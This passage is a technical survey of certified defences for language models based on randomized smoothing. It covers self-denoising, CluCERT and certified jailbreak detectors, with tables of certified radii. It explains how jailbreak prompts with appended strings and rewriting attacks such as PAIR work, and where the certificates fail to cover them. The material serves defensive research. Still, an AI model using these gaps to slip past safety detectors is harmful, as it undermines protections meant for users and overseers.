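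It is doubtful how much of this comes from filling in words. If too few words remain, the model may produce a sentence with a different meaning, so the method then deletes the masks instead of filling them. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) make this switch at 60% masking in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*. Certifying two changed words takes more than 70% masking, so filling in words can help only with certificates for a single word. For anything larger, the denoiser just removes masks that the model was not used to seeing.

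*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured average radii with ChatGPT-3.5, using 1,000 copies per text and α = 0.05, which is much looser than the usual 0.001.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masking | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

*Average certified radius in words, from Wang and colleagues.*

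Self-denoising adds 0.1 to 0.3 words to the radius. In all three rows, a language model first shortened the text to its most important words, and the radius measures changes to that shortened version. Changing the original text could alter which words are kept, so these figures aren't direct guarantees for the text a user typed.

CluCERT's own row has further problems. CluCERT replaces hidden words with synonyms that it apparently looks up from those words, but the proof requires copies that contain no information about them. It also groups the copies by meaning and counts votes only from the largest group, although the bound applies to votes over all masks.

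Denoising with text diffusion models may be closer to the image version of the method. These models learn to undo random masking or word substitution, just as image diffusion models learn to undo Gaussian noise. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used one as the denoiser when they tested smoothing against attacks.

### Certificates against jailbreaks

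A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, often with a string of odd characters added to the end. SmoothLLM, an early smoothing defence, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the responses are jailbroken. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails if at least k characters of the added string are changed.

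Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this rarely holds. On Llama 2, the success rate of one attack fell gradually with the number of character changes k, following the curve 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which never reaches zero. They assume instead that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k changes. In their example, with k = 6 and ε = 0.05, ten copies are enough for a 95% chance of stopping the attack. But the defender has to estimate ε from known attacks, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who designs a string to survive character changes. An ordinary smoothing certificate covers every change up to the stated size.

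Chen and colleagues obtained certificates of the ordinary kind by certifying a detector, a language model that labels prompts harmful or harmless. They replaced or masked each token (a word or part of a word) with probability β and measured the share of noisy copies that the detector flagged. For masking, if this share is pA, an attacker who replaces d tokens cannot push it below

pA − (1 − βᵈ)

because with probability βᵈ the noise hides all the changed tokens. They used β = 0.1. Even if the detector flags every copy, one replaced token could in the worst case reduce the share to 10%, and two could reduce it to 1%. With the usual threshold of one half, there would be no certificate at all. They therefore set the alarm to go off when the detector flags just 46 copies in a million.

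| Noise | GPT-4o | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-7B | Estimated limit set by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token masking | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| Token substitution | 2.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 1.02 | 2.12 |
| Character substitution | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 2.25 | 4.04 |

*Average certified radius of four detectors on 50 harmful requests, from Chen and colleagues. The first two rows count tokens and the third counts characters.*

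The last column estimates how many tokens or characters can change before a request might stop being harmful. These requests are short, and replacing about three tokens can remove the harmful meaning, so a detector that tracked meaning perfectly would have a radius of only about two. By this standard, GPT-4o's result is nearly as good as possible.

However, the low alarm threshold makes the detector hard to deploy. Raising it to 10% reduced the average radius to zero in the configurations Chen and colleagues tested. If the detector flags 46 in a million noisy copies of a prompt, a system that counts yes-or-no votes needs about 100,000 copies for a 99% chance of seeing even one flag. A harmless prompt would set off the alarm if the detector wrongly flagged as few as one noisy copy in 20,000. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless benchmark prompts, but they acknowledge that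 this does not measure the false-alarm rate on prompts in general.

### How far better models can help

Denoised smoothing lets a defender swap in a better denoiser or classifier, so certificates could improve whenever general-purpose models do. Results on ImageNet support this, since certified accuracy at radius 0.5 more than doubled between the custom denoisers and DDS, although nobody had trained the newer models for certified robustness. In the table of detectors, GPT-4o's radius for token substitution is twice Vicuna's. But Llama-3 does worse than the older Llama-2, so a newer model is not always a better base classifier.

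Better models also cannot recover information that the noise has destroyed. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating each harmful request five times, which gives a detector more evidence and makes the harmful meaning harder to remove. With token substitution at β = 0.25, the Llama-3 detector's average radius was 6.62 tokens. They estimate that a perfect detector could reach at most 7.96 under the same noise. The limit set by meaning was 14.60, about 8 tokens above the Llama-3 detector's radius, so a better detector could close at most 1.3 tokens of that gap. Closing the rest would require a different kind of noise, perhaps one that treats important words differently, but certifying with such noise is much harder.

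The number of calls is a growing problem, because newer models often do more work per answer. Certifying GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts on the 50 requests took a million noisy copies of each request, or 50 million for each type of noise. Using 10,000 copies of each instead would lower the radius only modestly. Across six test configurations, the average fell from 1.63 to 1.37 tokens. But if a model spends an hour on a task, even 10,000 runs would take more than a year of computing time.

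Long outputs make the vote difficult. A judge can group short factual answers by meaning, but two essays or programs for the same request may differ in many ways that matter to the user. The defender can certify a narrow property, such as whether a program passes a fixed set of tests, but that certificate doesn't cover anything else about the output.

Many attacks on language models go beyond small changes to the input. An attacker who writes the whole prompt can rephrase the request instead of replacing two words, and one who uploads the whole image can choose a different picture. Ji and colleagues tested self-denoising against PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite prompts. With 30% of words masked, the defended model refused 68% of the harmful requests, compared with 28% without a defence. This result covers only one attack and is not a certificate, since at 30% masking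 the formula cannot certify robustness to even one changed word.

The certificates of Chen and colleagues also do not cover insertions or deletions, only token replacements. To approximate an attack that appends a string, they padded each prompt in advance and certified replacements after its first ten tokens. The Llama-3 detector's average certified radius in this setting was 6.41 tokens, but the strings in their attack tests were 20 tokens long.

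The certificates are better suited to cases where an attacker can make only small changes to an input that someone else supplied, such as altering a few words in a customer's review or adding faint noise to a photograph.
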